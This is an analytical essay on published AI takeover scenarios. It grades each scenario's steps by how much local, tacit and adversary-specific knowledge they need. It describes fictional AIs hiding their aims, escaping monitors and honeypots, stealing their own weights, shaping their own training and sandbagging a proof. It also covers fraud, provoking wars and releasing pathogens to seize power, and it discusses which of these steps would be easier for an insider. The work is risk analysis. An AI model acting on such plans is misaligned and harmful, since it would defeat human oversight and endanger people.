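# How much local, tacit and adversary-specific knowledge the steps of AI takeover scenarios need

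## The stages of a takeover and the kinds of knowledge they need

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain power over human affairs and people cannot get it back. Researchers, forecasters and essayists have written about the possibility for decades. Many of them argue only that it could happen. Others have published takeover scenarios, which describe step by step how it could happen, starting with an AI system on a company's computers and ending with a world that people no longer run.

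According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, proponents of detailed takeover scenarios say the detail forces critics to name the step they find implausible. Sceptics answer that individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. Much of the argument about single steps concerns how capable the AI would have to be, and experts disagree about that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A narrower question is what the AI would have to know at each step, and whether it could learn that by reading.

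Scenarios differ considerably in pace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the measures meant to contain it, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes sudden seizures of control from "gradual disempowerment", in which disruption builds up piece by piece. The definition above covers both kinds of scenario, as long as the account describes steps.

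### Six stages

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, listed eleven factors that affect whether an AI system seeking power would get it. They include money, computing power, human labour, social influence, automated infrastructure and the capacity to destroy. Earlier, the report gives examples of power-seeking behaviour, such as breaking out of a contained environment or making backup copies. These factors and behaviours form six stages when grouped by what the AI gains.

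| Stage | What the AI has at the end of it | Routes that Carlsmith lists |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the developer | The developer can no longer shut it down or retrain it | Breaking out, making backup copies, resisting monitoring |
| Money | Funds to spend as it chooses | Stealing, investing, selling goods and services, swaying wealthy people |
| Compute | Processors on which to run more copies or train new systems | Hacking, buying, renting, manufacturing |
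| Influence | People who act for it or in its favour | Payment, promises, persuasion, coercion, lobbying, meddling in politics |
| Physical infrastructure | Factories, laboratories, power supplies or robots under its control | Taking over automated sites, developing new technology |
| Decisive action | A position from which people cannot dislodge it | Weapons, surveillance, attacks on food, water or energy |

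Some of Carlsmith's entries, such as hacking, secrecy and close coordination among copies of one system, help with several stages and so fit no single row. The rows follow the usual order in the stories, but the order can vary. For example, an AI could earn money while its developer still controls it. The last stage also doesn't have to be violent. Carlsmith notes that an AI could gain power mainly peacefully, by providing goods and services that people want.

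He drew up the list partly to show how much can go wrong between seeking power and getting it. Success depends on the strength of the opposition as well as on the AI's abilities. Even a system that is brilliant at hacking by some absolute measure may fail against the defences of its day. Developing technology can require laboratories, workers and physical experiments, and improving the AI itself may require trial and error at real-world speed. All of these limit what an AI can work out from what it has read.

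### Knowledge that reading does not supply

Situated knowledge is knowledge tied to a place (local), a practice (tacit) or an opponent (adversary-specific), and general reading does not supply it.

Local knowledge consists of facts about particular people, firms, places and moments. Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) contrasts scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules, with "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper makes a living from knowing which tramp steamers are sailing half-empty, an estate agent knows which houses are available this week, and somebody in a factory knows that a machine is standing idle. This knowledge is simple, but it is scattered across many people and soon goes out of date. Hayek thought statistics could not convey it to a central office, because compiling them means lumping together things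 that differ in place and quality.

The economist Hayek was arguing against central planning, though critics of takeover scenarios have since used his argument. He also described how outsiders can use local knowledge they lack. The person who holds it has to make the decision himself or give his "active coöperation", so an outsider must win him over or pay him. An AI could borrow situated knowledge in this way from people who work for it, trust it or employ it. Prices can convey some of this knowledge without any conversation. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce, users everywhere begin to save it, and the higher price is all they need to know. An AI with money to spend could rely on prices too.

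Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts with a cyclist who can keep his balance but cannot say how. Lessons do not remove this difficulty, he argued, because the pupil has to discover whatever the instructions leave out. Medical students can read about the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside.

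The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins explains that relational tacit knowledge goes unstated only because its holder is keeping it secret or does not realise that the other person needs to hear it. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like a cyclist's balance. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group. Collins gives the example of a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but they cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because the society that eats the bread sets that standard. Collins thinks that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but he does not see how anyone could spell out collective knowledge without a scientific breakthrough in understanding social life.

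An AI could get relational knowledge by asking a good question or by stealing it. Somatic knowledge requires a body, but the AI could hire a person to supply one. Collective knowledge requires a member of the group. Someone who lacks a piece of tacit knowledge cannot easily tell which kind is missing because, as Collins points out, the kinds usually occur together and look alike from outside. His first study, published in 1974, followed scientists learning to build a new type of laser. Much of what they had to learn in person from earlier builders turned out to be merely relational.

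Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that a language model could hold tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, meaning that it represents rules implicitly and those rules drive its behaviour. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, maintain that the intelligence is in the humans. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), part of their case is that scientists decide which papers to take seriously by talking in small, closed groups, and that language models cannot currently access that talk. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Budding is concerned with what a network can absorb from its training data, and Collins and Thorne with what has never got into the data. A model may have absorbed a great deal of unwritten grammar and still lack the knowledge of which laboratory's results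 its rivals quietly ignore, and this second kind of knowledge is what matters for a takeover plan.

Adversary-specific knowledge is knowledge of how a particular opponent has arranged its defences and how it will react. Unlike the layout of a street, an opponent may change because someone has studied it. A goalkeeper can study film of every penalty a striker has taken, but a striker who knows this can shoot the other way. Defenders have the same difficulty with attackers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, observes that the standard frameworks for describing cyberattacks are organised around observed behaviour, so people build them after the attacks.

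New science is knowledge that nobody has yet, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease. A pharmacist's sense of which supplier tends to deliver late is situated knowledge, and the pharmacist already has it. People confuse the two kinds because both may require experiments. An AI can often get the pharmacist's knowledge with money or charm, but neither will get it a cure that no one has found. Some steps need both kinds of knowledge, as when a laboratory has to discover a new drug and a factory then has to learn to make it reliably.

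### The knowledge score

The knowledge score grades each step by the situated knowledge it needs.

- 0: general written knowledge is enough.
- 1: the step needs particular facts, which the AI can look up or ask for.
- 2: the step needs practice, and the AI can hire people who have it.
- 3: the AI must learn by its own trials, on matter or against an opponent who reacts.

In doubtful cases, a step gets the lowest score that fits. It scores 0 if a good library would supply the knowledge it needs, 1 if a search or a phone call would, 2 if somebody for hire already has the practice, and 3 if nobody does. A step that needs several pieces of knowledge takes the score of the most demanding one. Any need for new science goes in a note beside the score.

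Suppose that a well-read stranger wants to open a bakery in a foreign town he has never visited.

| Step | What it takes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Draw up a budget and choose a legal form for the firm | Textbooks and the country's published law | 0 |
| Find premises and get permits | Rents, vacancies and the town hall's rules, all of which he can get by phone | 1 |
| Bake bread that the town will buy | Trained hands and a feel for what passes locally as a good loaf, both of which a local baker has | 2 |
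| Win customers from the bakery across the square | How its owner answers lower prices and longer hours | 3 |

The baking step repeats Collins's example of the baker. The recipe alone would score 0, but the stranger also has to rely on someone else's judgement of the loaf. The last step would still score 3 if he hired the rival's former assistant. She would know the owner's habits and costs, but not how he would respond to a threat he has never faced, which quite possibly he doesn't know himself.

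A low score does not guarantee that a step will succeed. An estate agent may quote a newcomer the correct rent for a shop but not mention that the bus stop moved last spring and the morning trade moved with it, because it doesn't occur to him that the newcomer wouldn't know. Collins calls this "mismatched saliences". The newcomer could have found out with one phone call, but he didn't know what to ask.

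A score of 2 also assumes that the stranger can pay a willing employee and has no reason to hide what he is doing. An AI that has no funds yet, or that can't risk revealing itself, may find the same step much harder than the stranger would. For every step scored 2, it is therefore worth checking what the AI already has by that point in the scenario.

To score a scenario, then, a reader splits it into steps, assigns each step to a stage, gives it a number and looks at where the high numbers fall. No published study appears to have done this. The nearest is Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, which breaks a fast AI catastrophe into a chain of six conditions:

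1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It either has the knowledge it needs or lacks it.
3. If it lacks the knowledge, it acquires it quickly or slowly.
4. It turns knowledge into control, again quickly or slowly.
5. Control and knowledge together make it competent to cause a catastrophe.
6. It misuses that competence soon, later or never.

The fast catastrophe follows if the system exists, has the knowledge or gets it quickly, converts it quickly and misuses the result at once. Luuk counts as accessible knowledge whatever the system can read under its initial permissions. Anything it gains by breaking in counts as control, and anything it has to measure must wait for experiments. This boundary is close to the one between a score of 0 and any higher score. But the chain includes knowledge only as a requirement on the whole attempt, so it cannot show which steps need the most.

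Other related work grades different things. Zhang grades human attackers on six attributes, including prior domain knowledge. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) plots existing scenarios on a graph and derives three degrees of lost control from it. The scores for the eight scenarios in the following sections are therefore this report's own judgements, and a careful reader could well differ by a point on some steps.

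### The late-knowledge claim

In the bakery plan, the scores rise from 0 to 3 because the rival has nothing to react to until there is a shop. The late-knowledge claim is that takeovers follow the same pattern, with the steps that need the most situated knowledge coming last. On this view, an AI could get free of its developer, make money and acquire compute through steps that score 0 or 1, and would face steps that score 3 only when it had to run factories or defeat an opponent.

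If the claim is true, an AI could gain a great deal before its ignorance showed. Two cases from Carlsmith show why delay is dangerous. A laboratory that notices its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can simply shut it down, but a system that has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers might be very hard to eradicate. Early gains would also pay for knowledge the AI needs later. An AI with money and helpers can hire people to get it through every step that scores 2, so only the steps that score 3 could still stop it.

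If the early steps are the demanding ones, early plans would misfire while people could still act. Carlsmith uses the term "warning shots" for attempts by comparatively weak systems that people see and correct, and he thinks serious incidents would probably bring product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, is much more sceptical. He draws on Polanyi and predicts that AI will never succeed at tasks such as managing a company or resolving a dispute. If he is right, an AI would get stuck at the stage of gaining money and influence. The record of AI agents in business is a better test of this prediction than Polanyi's work.

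Misfires help only if people notice them and draw the right lesson, and Carlsmith doubts people reliably would. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems can better predict which attempts people will catch, so warnings may become rarer as the systems become more dangerous.

The claim could also be false because the last steps, like the earlier ones, need little situated knowledge. In that case, a lack of such knowledge would not hold an AI back at any stage. So how high the late steps score matters as much as the order of the scores.

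So do the consequences of failure. A repeatable step is one that an AI can try many times with little loss, as the stranger can throw away a bad batch of dough. With a one-shot step, the first failure ends the plan. An AI can learn a repeatable step that scores 3 by trial and error, but it would have to find somewhere to rehearse a one-shot step with the same score.

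## Scenarios in which the AI acts on its own

In four of the eight scenarios, the AI plans the takeover and carries it out itself. It hires, deceives or harms people, but nobody knowingly hands over control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) observes that arguments for a sudden takeover typically leave out the physical pathway. These four scenarios each describe one, though Bostrom's is little more than an outline.

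Two conventions keep the scores comparable. Buying a standard product from a catalogue scores 1, not 2, because the buyer needs to know only the price and terms. Research that an AI can do entirely inside a computer counts as new science and scores 0.

### Yudkowsky's week

The oldest and shortest of the four scenarios is in Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Its AI thinks about a million times faster than a person and seeks what Yudkowsky calls rapid infrastructure, meaning tools that change the physical world at the AI's own speed.

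| Step | Stage | Score | Where the AI gets the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to design proteins that do a chosen job | Physical infrastructure | 0, new science | It works it out from existing data |
| Order the molecules from a mail-order laboratory | Physical infrastructure | 1 | It looks up what the laboratories sell |
| Find someone to receive the vials and mix them | Influence | 2 | The helper has the hands and the bench |
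| Obtain a first, crude molecular machine that takes instructions | Physical infrastructure | 3, new science | It calculates in advance how the mixture will behave |
| Use that machine to build better ones, up to machinery that copies itself | Physical infrastructure | 3, new science | Each generation of machines helps to make the next |
| Rearrange the world's matter as it likes | Decisive action | 0 | It needs no more, because nobody has time to react |

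Yudkowsky's scenario barely covers several stages of a takeover. The AI needs little money beyond a laboratory's bill and a courier's fee, and Yudkowsky's only financial suggestion is that it might pay for faster delivery. It has to influence only one person, whom it pays, blackmails or fools. It already has its processors and an internet connection, and no developer is watching it. The scenario is therefore not evidence that the early stages of a takeover need little situated knowledge, because it starts after most of them.

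Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that critics in 2008 disputed the protein step of the scenario. Predicting how a protein folds into its working shape was a famous unsolved problem, and they suggested that it might take quantum computers, or a thousand years of experiments even for a mind that worked a million times faster than evolution. Yudkowsky replied that a mutated protein must usually resemble its parent, or natural selection could not work, so the problem had to contain regularities that an intelligent system could learn. He had claimed only that a superintelligence could predict the shapes of a few proteins that it chose because they were easy. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold systems have since learned to predict almost all natural protein shapes.

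Yudkowsky was right that AI could predict protein structures, so that step scores 0. But this doesn't settle whether an AI could design the molecular machine. AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, whereas nobody has measured how a beaker of newly invented proteins behaves as a machine, because no such beaker exists. Yudkowsky and Soares note that even the sceptics of 2008 didn't think the remaining engineering looked hard. That is weak evidence, because people who think they have found a fatal flaw in the first step rarely examine the fourth closely.

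The timetable makes the difficulty worse. Yudkowsky imagines about a week between solving protein folding and having rapid infrastructure. At a millionfold speed-up, that gives the AI roughly 19,500 years to think, but the laboratory still has only a week. If an order takes three days to arrive, the AI has time for two orders, and the first machine has to work on the first or second attempt. The AI could try again after a failed vial, but each repeat would take days and use up the helper's patience. Yudkowsky does not insist on the details. He says that a smarter mind might find a better way, and that an AI whose path was blocked would take another.

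In the last row, conquering the world scores 0 because the AI acts too fast for anyone to oppose it. In Yudkowsky's account, an AI with molecular machinery doesn't need armies or blackmail, and people lose before they have decided to act. The AI therefore never has to learn how a general or a president would respond, and its only difficulty is controlling matter.

### Bostrom's four phases

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014, chapter 6) gives a more general account, dividing a takeover into four phases. In the first, before "criticality", programmers do most of the work of improving a "seed AI". In the second, recursive self-improvement, the AI does most of that work itself and becomes strongly superintelligent by the end. It then hides its intentions while it prepares, so that nobody shuts it down. Finally, it acts openly because it no longer has reason to hide.

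The table splits the covert phase because it contains several steps with quite different demands. Self-improvement doesn't fit neatly into any of the six stages, but the table puts it under compute because most of the gain is better use of processors.

| Step | Stage | Score | Where the AI gets the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-criticality: become able to help with AI research | Compute | 2 | Its programmers have the practice |
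| Recursive self-improvement | Compute | 0, new science | It does research on itself |
| Covert preparation: hide its aims | Independence | 3 | It models its programmers |
| Covert preparation: get out, if its developers have confined it | Independence | 3 | It persuades its gatekeepers or finds a security flaw |
| Covert preparation: gather money, hardware and helpers | Money, compute, influence | 2 | It steals, does paid work and recruits people |
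| Covert preparation: develop the technology for the last phase | Physical infrastructure | 3, new science | It does its own research |
| Overt implementation | Decisive action | 3 | It relies on the plan it made in secret |

The last phase of Bostrom's scenario scores 3, unlike Yudkowsky's last step, because people are watching by then. Bostrom deliberately leaves the means open, but he allows that the AI may begin by killing everyone. A weapon too fast for anyone to respond to would lower the score to 0.

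A step scores 3 as soon as the AI has something to hide from people who could switch it off. Bostrom makes hiding look easier by placing it after the intelligence explosion, when the AI is far cleverer than its programmers. An AI that had to start hiding earlier, while it still needed its programmers to improve it, would have much less ability to deceive them.

Bostrom also lists six "superpowers", which are strategically important tasks and the skills that go with them. Each superpower implicitly requires some situated knowledge.

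| Superpower | What it lets the AI do | Situated knowledge that success would take |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improve itself | The developer's working practice, at least at the start |
| Strategizing | Reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents | How those opponents will respond |
| Social manipulation | Recruit supporters, win over gatekeepers, persuade states | Who these people are and what they want |
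| Hacking | Leave confinement, take money, computers and infrastructure | How each target has arranged its defences |
| Technology research | Build weapons and surveillance systems | How new materials and machines behave in practice |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy influence, services and hardware | What particular customers need and whom they trust |

According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8*, a system has one of these superpowers only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation at that task. This defines a superpower by success at the task, so it assumes the system has or can get whatever knowledge success requires. For example, a system that can persuade any gatekeeper must already know enough about that gatekeeper or be able to find out. The list is a good inventory of what an AI might want to be good at, but it doesn't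 show how the AI would come to know the things in the right-hand column.

Bostrom does argue for granting all this to the AI. He says a system that is very good at improving itself can build whatever mental skills it lacks, including empathy and political acumen, which puts those skills within what he calls its indirect reach. He thinks people mistakenly picture an advanced AI as a clever nerd with plenty of book learning and no social sense, though he allows that this picture may suit an immature seed AI.

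The argument is good as far as skills go. Political acumen is a general ability, and a self-improving system might well design it into itself. But which two officials in a ministry stopped speaking last month is a local fact, and the system couldn't learn it by redesigning itself. Hayek's shipper, who knows which steamers are sailing half-empty, has the same kind of advantage over a cleverer rival who doesn't. Better social skills would make local knowledge easier to get, because they would help the AI ask the right person and infer more from the answer, but the AI would still have to get that knowledge from somebody.

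Bostrom makes a related point about an AI that is good only at engineering. He writes that such a system might need much wider abilities, because it would have to interpret what users want, cope with unexpected faults and procure materials. He also thinks a superintelligence could favour designs that need little testing.

Other objections concern the link between intelligence and power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who notes that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared without giving any animal comparable power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence facing people to a human facing a mouse, and Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant facing a mouse. *Superintelligence 8* also raises the possibility that humans owe their position more to passing on what they learn than to raw intelligence. If so, an AI's great advantage would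 be that it has read nearly everything, which would help it little where the knowledge it needs has not been written down.

### Clymer's U3

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) is a much more concrete story, posted to the forum LessWrong. It begins in early 2025. A company trains an AI called U3 through loops of self-improvement, and U3 soon automates the company's research. U3 acquires aims of its own while appearing to cooperate. Some people worry about its alignment and the thoughts of U3 that they can't decipher, but the company carries on because of commercial and geopolitical competition.

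The right-hand column below gives the most natural source of the knowledge in each situation.

| Step | Stage | Score | Likely source of the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the company's research | Compute | 2, new science | The staff it works with |
| Keep up a cooperative front | Independence | 3 | Its training, in which it sees what the company rewards |
| Gain hidden control of the company's systems and sabotage its safety measures | Independence | 1 | Its daily work on those systems |
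| Spread to rival nations and rogue networks | Independence, compute | 2 | People there who want to use it |
| Prepare hidden industrial bases | Physical infrastructure | 2 | Human collaborators |
| Provoke a war between major powers with fabricated intelligence | Influence | 3 | Facts from its copies on several sides, but no rehearsal |
| Release engineered pathogens | Decisive action | 3, new science | Its own research |
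| Rebuild from the bases, outpace what remains of governments and confine the survivors | Physical infrastructure, decisive action | 3 | Its collaborators at first, then its own trials |

Provoking the war takes more adversary-specific knowledge than any other step in the four scenarios. The forged evidence has to fool intelligence analysts, who look for forgeries, and then lead governments to fight. A government may not know in advance how it would behave in such a crisis, so even a spy with perfect access could not find out. By this point U3 is running inside rival nations, so it could presumably read what each side believes about the other and learn from that what sort of forgery each would find credible.

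The step is somewhat easier than it sounds, for two reasons. U3 can use any war that keeps strong states busy and leaves them weaker. And analysts who exposed a forgery would probably suspect another government before suspecting an AI, so U3 might get a second attempt. But a failed forgery could also put every agency on guard, which would make the step much harder.

The pathogens in the story include "mirror life", hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of ordinary ones. Nobody has made such an organism, so this part needs new science. It also needs laboratory trials, and the release is close to a one-shot step. Trials can test what a disease does to cells or animals, but they can't fully predict how it will spread among billions of people who change their behaviour once they hear of it.

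The industrial bases get a 2 while U3 is preparing them and a 3 once it has to depend on them, because its attack destroys much of the outside knowledge it had been drawing on. If a pump breaks before the attack, someone at the base can call the manufacturer. Afterwards, the manufacturer may no longer exist, and the engineer who understood the pump may be dead. U3's collaborators can replace only the knowledge they happen to have. Clymer sensibly has U3 prepare the bases beforehand, but it is hard to judge whether the preparations would be enough, because nobody has run an industrial base after losing the economy that supplied it.

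### Sable

Yudkowsky wrote his second scenario with Nate Soares, seventeen years after the first was published in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The story takes up three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Yudkowsky and Soares warn that only the story's ending is a prediction. In it, a company called Galvanic has just trained a model named Sable and runs it overnight on 200,000 graphics processors (GPUs) to see whether it can solve some famous mathematical problems. In sixteen hours Sable does about as much thinking as a person could do in fourteen thousand years.

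| Step | Stage | Score | Where Sable gets the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose the inhibitions that Galvanic trained into it | Independence | 0 | It needs none, because the safeguards fail by accident |
| Shape its next round of training so that later copies share its plan | Independence | 3, new science | It reasons about its own training and about Galvanic |
| Steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model | Independence | 1 | Copies of it work inside Galvanic |
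| Obtain 2,000 GPUs and the money for them | Money, compute | 1 | It looks for badly guarded targets |
| Tamper with Sable-mini, the version for the general public | Influence | 1 | Copies of it work inside Galvanic |
| Earn salaries as a freelancer and run frauds | Money | 1 | It finds firms and people who ask few questions |
| Recruit followers, criminals and useful contacts | Influence | 2 | Sable-mini's users tell it about themselves |
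| Gain access to laboratories and robots | Physical infrastructure | 2 | Researchers and other helpers have the practice |
| Hold back rival AI companies | Decisive action | 3 | It breaks in and tries many kinds of sabotage |
| Cause a pandemic for which it supplies the cures | Decisive action | 3, new science | A specialised version of itself designs the virus |
| Fill the economy with robots | Physical infrastructure | 2 | Surviving workers keep the factories running |
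| Redesign itself | Compute | 0, new science | It comes to understand its own workings |
| Build molecular machinery in about a week | Physical infrastructure | 3, new science | It runs fast experiments |
| Use up the Earth | Decisive action | 0 | It needs no more, because nobody can resist |

In the first row, Sable escapes monitoring by accident, without having studied the monitor. Galvanic has a smaller AI that checks Sable's reasoning for signs of rebellion. About an hour into the run, Sable has found so many new ways of thinking about mathematics that the smaller AI can no longer interpret its reasoning, and some of Sable's trained inhibitions stop working too. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether this was lucky, and reply that if Galvanic had caught the problem, some less careful company would have gone ahead. Their reply relies on there being many systems at many companies, one of which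 will eventually escape detection. An accident like this requires no knowledge, which weakens the hope that ignorance will stop an AI at the first stage.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists several ways to get money and processors, including theft, fraud, blackmail and honest work, and says that it doesn't matter which one succeeds. This is reasonable for these steps, because there are many targets and a failure at one bank rarely warns all the others. Human thieves have also succeeded at this, and the book mentions the $1.46 billion stolen from the Bybit cryptocurrency exchange in 2025. Sable also ends up with only 2,000 GPUs, one per cent of what Galvanic gave it for the overnight run.

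On the book's website, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* extends the same reasoning to laboratories. It argues that if people locked down the internet and the companies that synthesise DNA, a superintelligence would use some other channel, such as a cult of its own or robots that build a secret laboratory. But extra channels help the AI only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Bribing researchers, misleading founders and buying from discreet suppliers all depend on people not reporting odd requests, and one well-publicised case could make all these people more careful at once.

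Sable relies on other people's knowledge more than any other AI in these scenarios, and the story explains how it gets their help. By the time it needs laboratory skill, it has money from theft and salaries and a huge number of acquaintances, and it can pay helpers while hiding its purpose from them. Sable-mini talks to the general public, so Sable can keep a small file on every person and look for the lonely, the jaded and the corruptible. It finds an isolated man in North Dakota, arranges for him to get rich by gambling, and has him keep half a dozen robots in his barn. For bench work, it looks for a researcher who takes bribes.

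Sable does less well where it has no foothold. It breaks into rival AI companies, sabotages their training runs, spreads scandals about their researchers and encourages lawsuits. Some of this works, but a few laboratories keep their data centres off the internet, and Sable can't slow them. Its fear that one of them will build a competitor pushes it towards the pandemic. The story could easily have had Sable win this contest too, but its lack of access to these laboratories forces it to take a large risk early.

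A lack of local knowledge stops Sable again when it considers a virus that would kill only the researchers at military laboratories. It drops the idea because it can't find out each researcher's DNA. Instead, it makes almost everybody ill and then chooses whom to save. Patients need a cure that suits their own genes, so they ask Sable-mini for help and give it the genomes that Sable could not collect beforehand.

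The pandemic still warrants a 3. The virus has to cause the right illnesses after the right delay in people it has never infected before, and governments have to respond by giving AI more processors and factories. Nobody can rehearse this. A virus that killed too quickly would wreck the economy that Sable still depends on, and one that killed too few people would leave its rivals at work. Sable gets only one chance at the release, but it can correct errors afterwards because it designs the cures and sees the results in every patient. Half a year after the outbreak, a tenth of the world's population is dead.

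Sable holds back from killing everyone because it needs people to run the supply chain that mines metals and turns them into robots and chips. It keeps the economy barely alive so that frightened workers go on supplying their skills. U3, the AI in Clymer's story, accepts the collapse of the world economy and then has to rebuild from its bases. Putting robots into the economy therefore scores 2 in the Sable story, while rebuilding scores 3 in Clymer's.

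Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable works out how to redesign itself without changing what it wants. Its earlier attempts had failed because training a smarter version would have produced a system with different preferences. The next stage takes a week, as in the 2008 scenario. The new superintelligence runs a few biological experiments in parallel, builds replacements for the cell's ribosomes, and uses those to make tougher machines. Yudkowsky and Soares add that it would make no difference if this took a month instead.

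They can say so because the AI's circumstances are completely different. The AI of 2008 had a mail-order account and one helper, while Sable has laboratories, robots and a shrinking human population that already depends on it. The physical step still scores 3, but if the first machine fails, Sable can try again the next day and nobody will stop it. This makes Yudkowsky's second story much easier to believe on this point than his first.

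### What a place inside the developer supplies

In both recent stories, the AI needs adversary-specific knowledge even to become independent. An outsider trying to seize a frontier AI company's systems would have to learn how the company had laid out its defences, who watched them and how those people would respond to an alarm. U3 and Sable start on the inside, which changes what they have to learn.

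An AI inside the company can look up how its systems are laid out. U3 does its company's research and works in the systems that it later controls. Copies of Sable write code inside Galvanic, so they can see how data moves and can alter the logs that would have recorded the theft. These steps score 1 for an insider but would score 3 for an outsider.

Knowledge of people comes partly from training data. Sable has read the personal writings of most Galvanic employees and knows which of them would feel sorriest for a mistreated AI. It considers persuading that person to smuggle it out. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who thought in 2022 that one of the company's AIs seemed sentient. He published his conversations with it, and Google fired him. Sable would have needed somebody who felt as Lemoine did but kept quiet about it. Personal writings might reveal the sympathy,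 but they are a much poorer guide to what the person would do next. Sable eventually chooses a plan that doesn't depend on anyone's discretion.

The developer's reaction is the hardest thing for the AI to predict, and training helps the AI learn it. Galvanic put fake escape routes and tempting traps on its servers and trained earlier versions of Sable until they stopped falling for them. The company meant to teach obedience, but it also let its AI practise many times, and fail safely, against the opponent it would later have to deceive. An escape attempt would normally be a one-shot step, but training makes a good part of it repeatable. Clymer's U3 could learn to keep up its cooperative front in much the same way.

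A system learns from such practice only about the traps it has met, and perhaps about the habits of the people who set them. It doesn't learn about a trap that the developer has kept out of training. Galvanic had also validated its safeguards on weaker models, and the versions that learned to avoid the traps had never run on 200,000 GPUs. Both sides were facing something new that night, and the accident with the alarm happened to favour Sable.

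Sable's own method of escape is to arrange its answers so that Galvanic's next round of training will reinforce the thoughts it wants to pass on. This is harder than it looks, because Sable has to predict both how the training will change its weights and how the engineers will treat the results. It also holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, because the proof would attract unwelcome attention. Sable gets only one attempt at the escape. The training method is new and no human expert has practised manipulating it, so the step scores 3 even for an insider.

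AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a simpler version of the scenario, made for a 40-minute video. In this version, Sable more closely resembles today's language models and adjusts its own weights directly. It therefore doesn't have to predict what Galvanic's engineers will reward the next day, but it would have to reach its weights without raising an alarm. In the book, Sable also considers adjusting its weights directly, sees that this would mean breaking out of its container, and drops the idea because it has been trained against such thoughts. Both methods require some knowledge specific to Galvanic.

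The insider's low scores also depend on how the developer behaves. In Clymer's scenario, the company largely ignores its worries about U3, and there is little to learn about an opponent that hardly reacts. Galvanic takes more care, but it still lets copies of Sable work on its own systems soon after the overnight run, with some of their reasoning in a language that nobody can read properly. The table's score of 1 for stealing the weights partly reflects Galvanic's behaviour, and it would move back towards 3 for a company that kept its AI away from its logs and security tools and had people check them by other means.

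An insider's knowledge of one company is also of little use against the next opponent. Sable knows Galvanic thoroughly but can't reach a laboratory that stays off the internet. U3 avoids this problem by spreading into rival nations before it sets them against each other, so it is already working inside a country when it has to fool that country's government.

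## Scenarios in which people supply the knowledge

In the remaining four scenarios, companies, governments and armies keep adopting AI because it is useful, and they give it money, processors, records and staff so that it can do its job. The situated knowledge that comes with the job is borrowed, because the AI gets it from people who employ it, trust it or work for it. Hayek's shipper, for example, would willingly tell the system that plans his cargoes which steamers are sailing half-empty, though he has no reason to tell a stranger.

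A score of 2 in the tables below means that a step requires practice, whether an employer or user provides it for free or the AI hires people to supply it.

### Tegmark's Omega Team

The MIT professor Max Tegmark opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a short story, reprinted in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*. In it, the Omegas, a secretive group inside a technology company, build an AI called Prometheus and use it to take over the world. They keep it off the internet, give it a copy of much of the web to learn from, and let it send messages and documents only to a computer they control. Prometheus has poor social skills at first. The Omegas and the people they hire carry out the plan.

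| Step | Stage | Score | Where the knowledge comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign Prometheus over a weekend | Compute | 0, new science | It does research on itself |
| Earn money from online piecework | Money | 1 | The Omegas have looked into the marketplace |
| Sell films and series | Money | 2 | Existing films and reviews, then the audience |
| Hide who owns the companies | Independence | 2 | Hired lawyers and spokespeople |
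| Build data centres | Compute | 2 | Hired engineers |
| Develop new computer hardware, batteries and robots | Physical infrastructure | 3, new science | Hired scientists test what Prometheus proposes |
| Win trust with news channels | Influence | 2 | Hired journalists and paid informants |
| Change what voters want and win elections | Influence | 3 | Results in one country after another |
| Replace governments and topple those that resist | Decisive action | 3 | Prometheus's advice, from sources that Tegmark leaves open |

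The Omegas first make money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks such as transcribing audio. Prometheus writes software to do about half the types of task, and the Omegas earn more than two dollars for every dollar they spend on rented computers. They had opened thousands of accounts under invented names months earlier, and they limit their earnings to about a million dollars a day because more would attract attention. The Omegas supply all the situated knowledge in this step, so Prometheus doesn't have to know how many accounts Amazon will tolerate.

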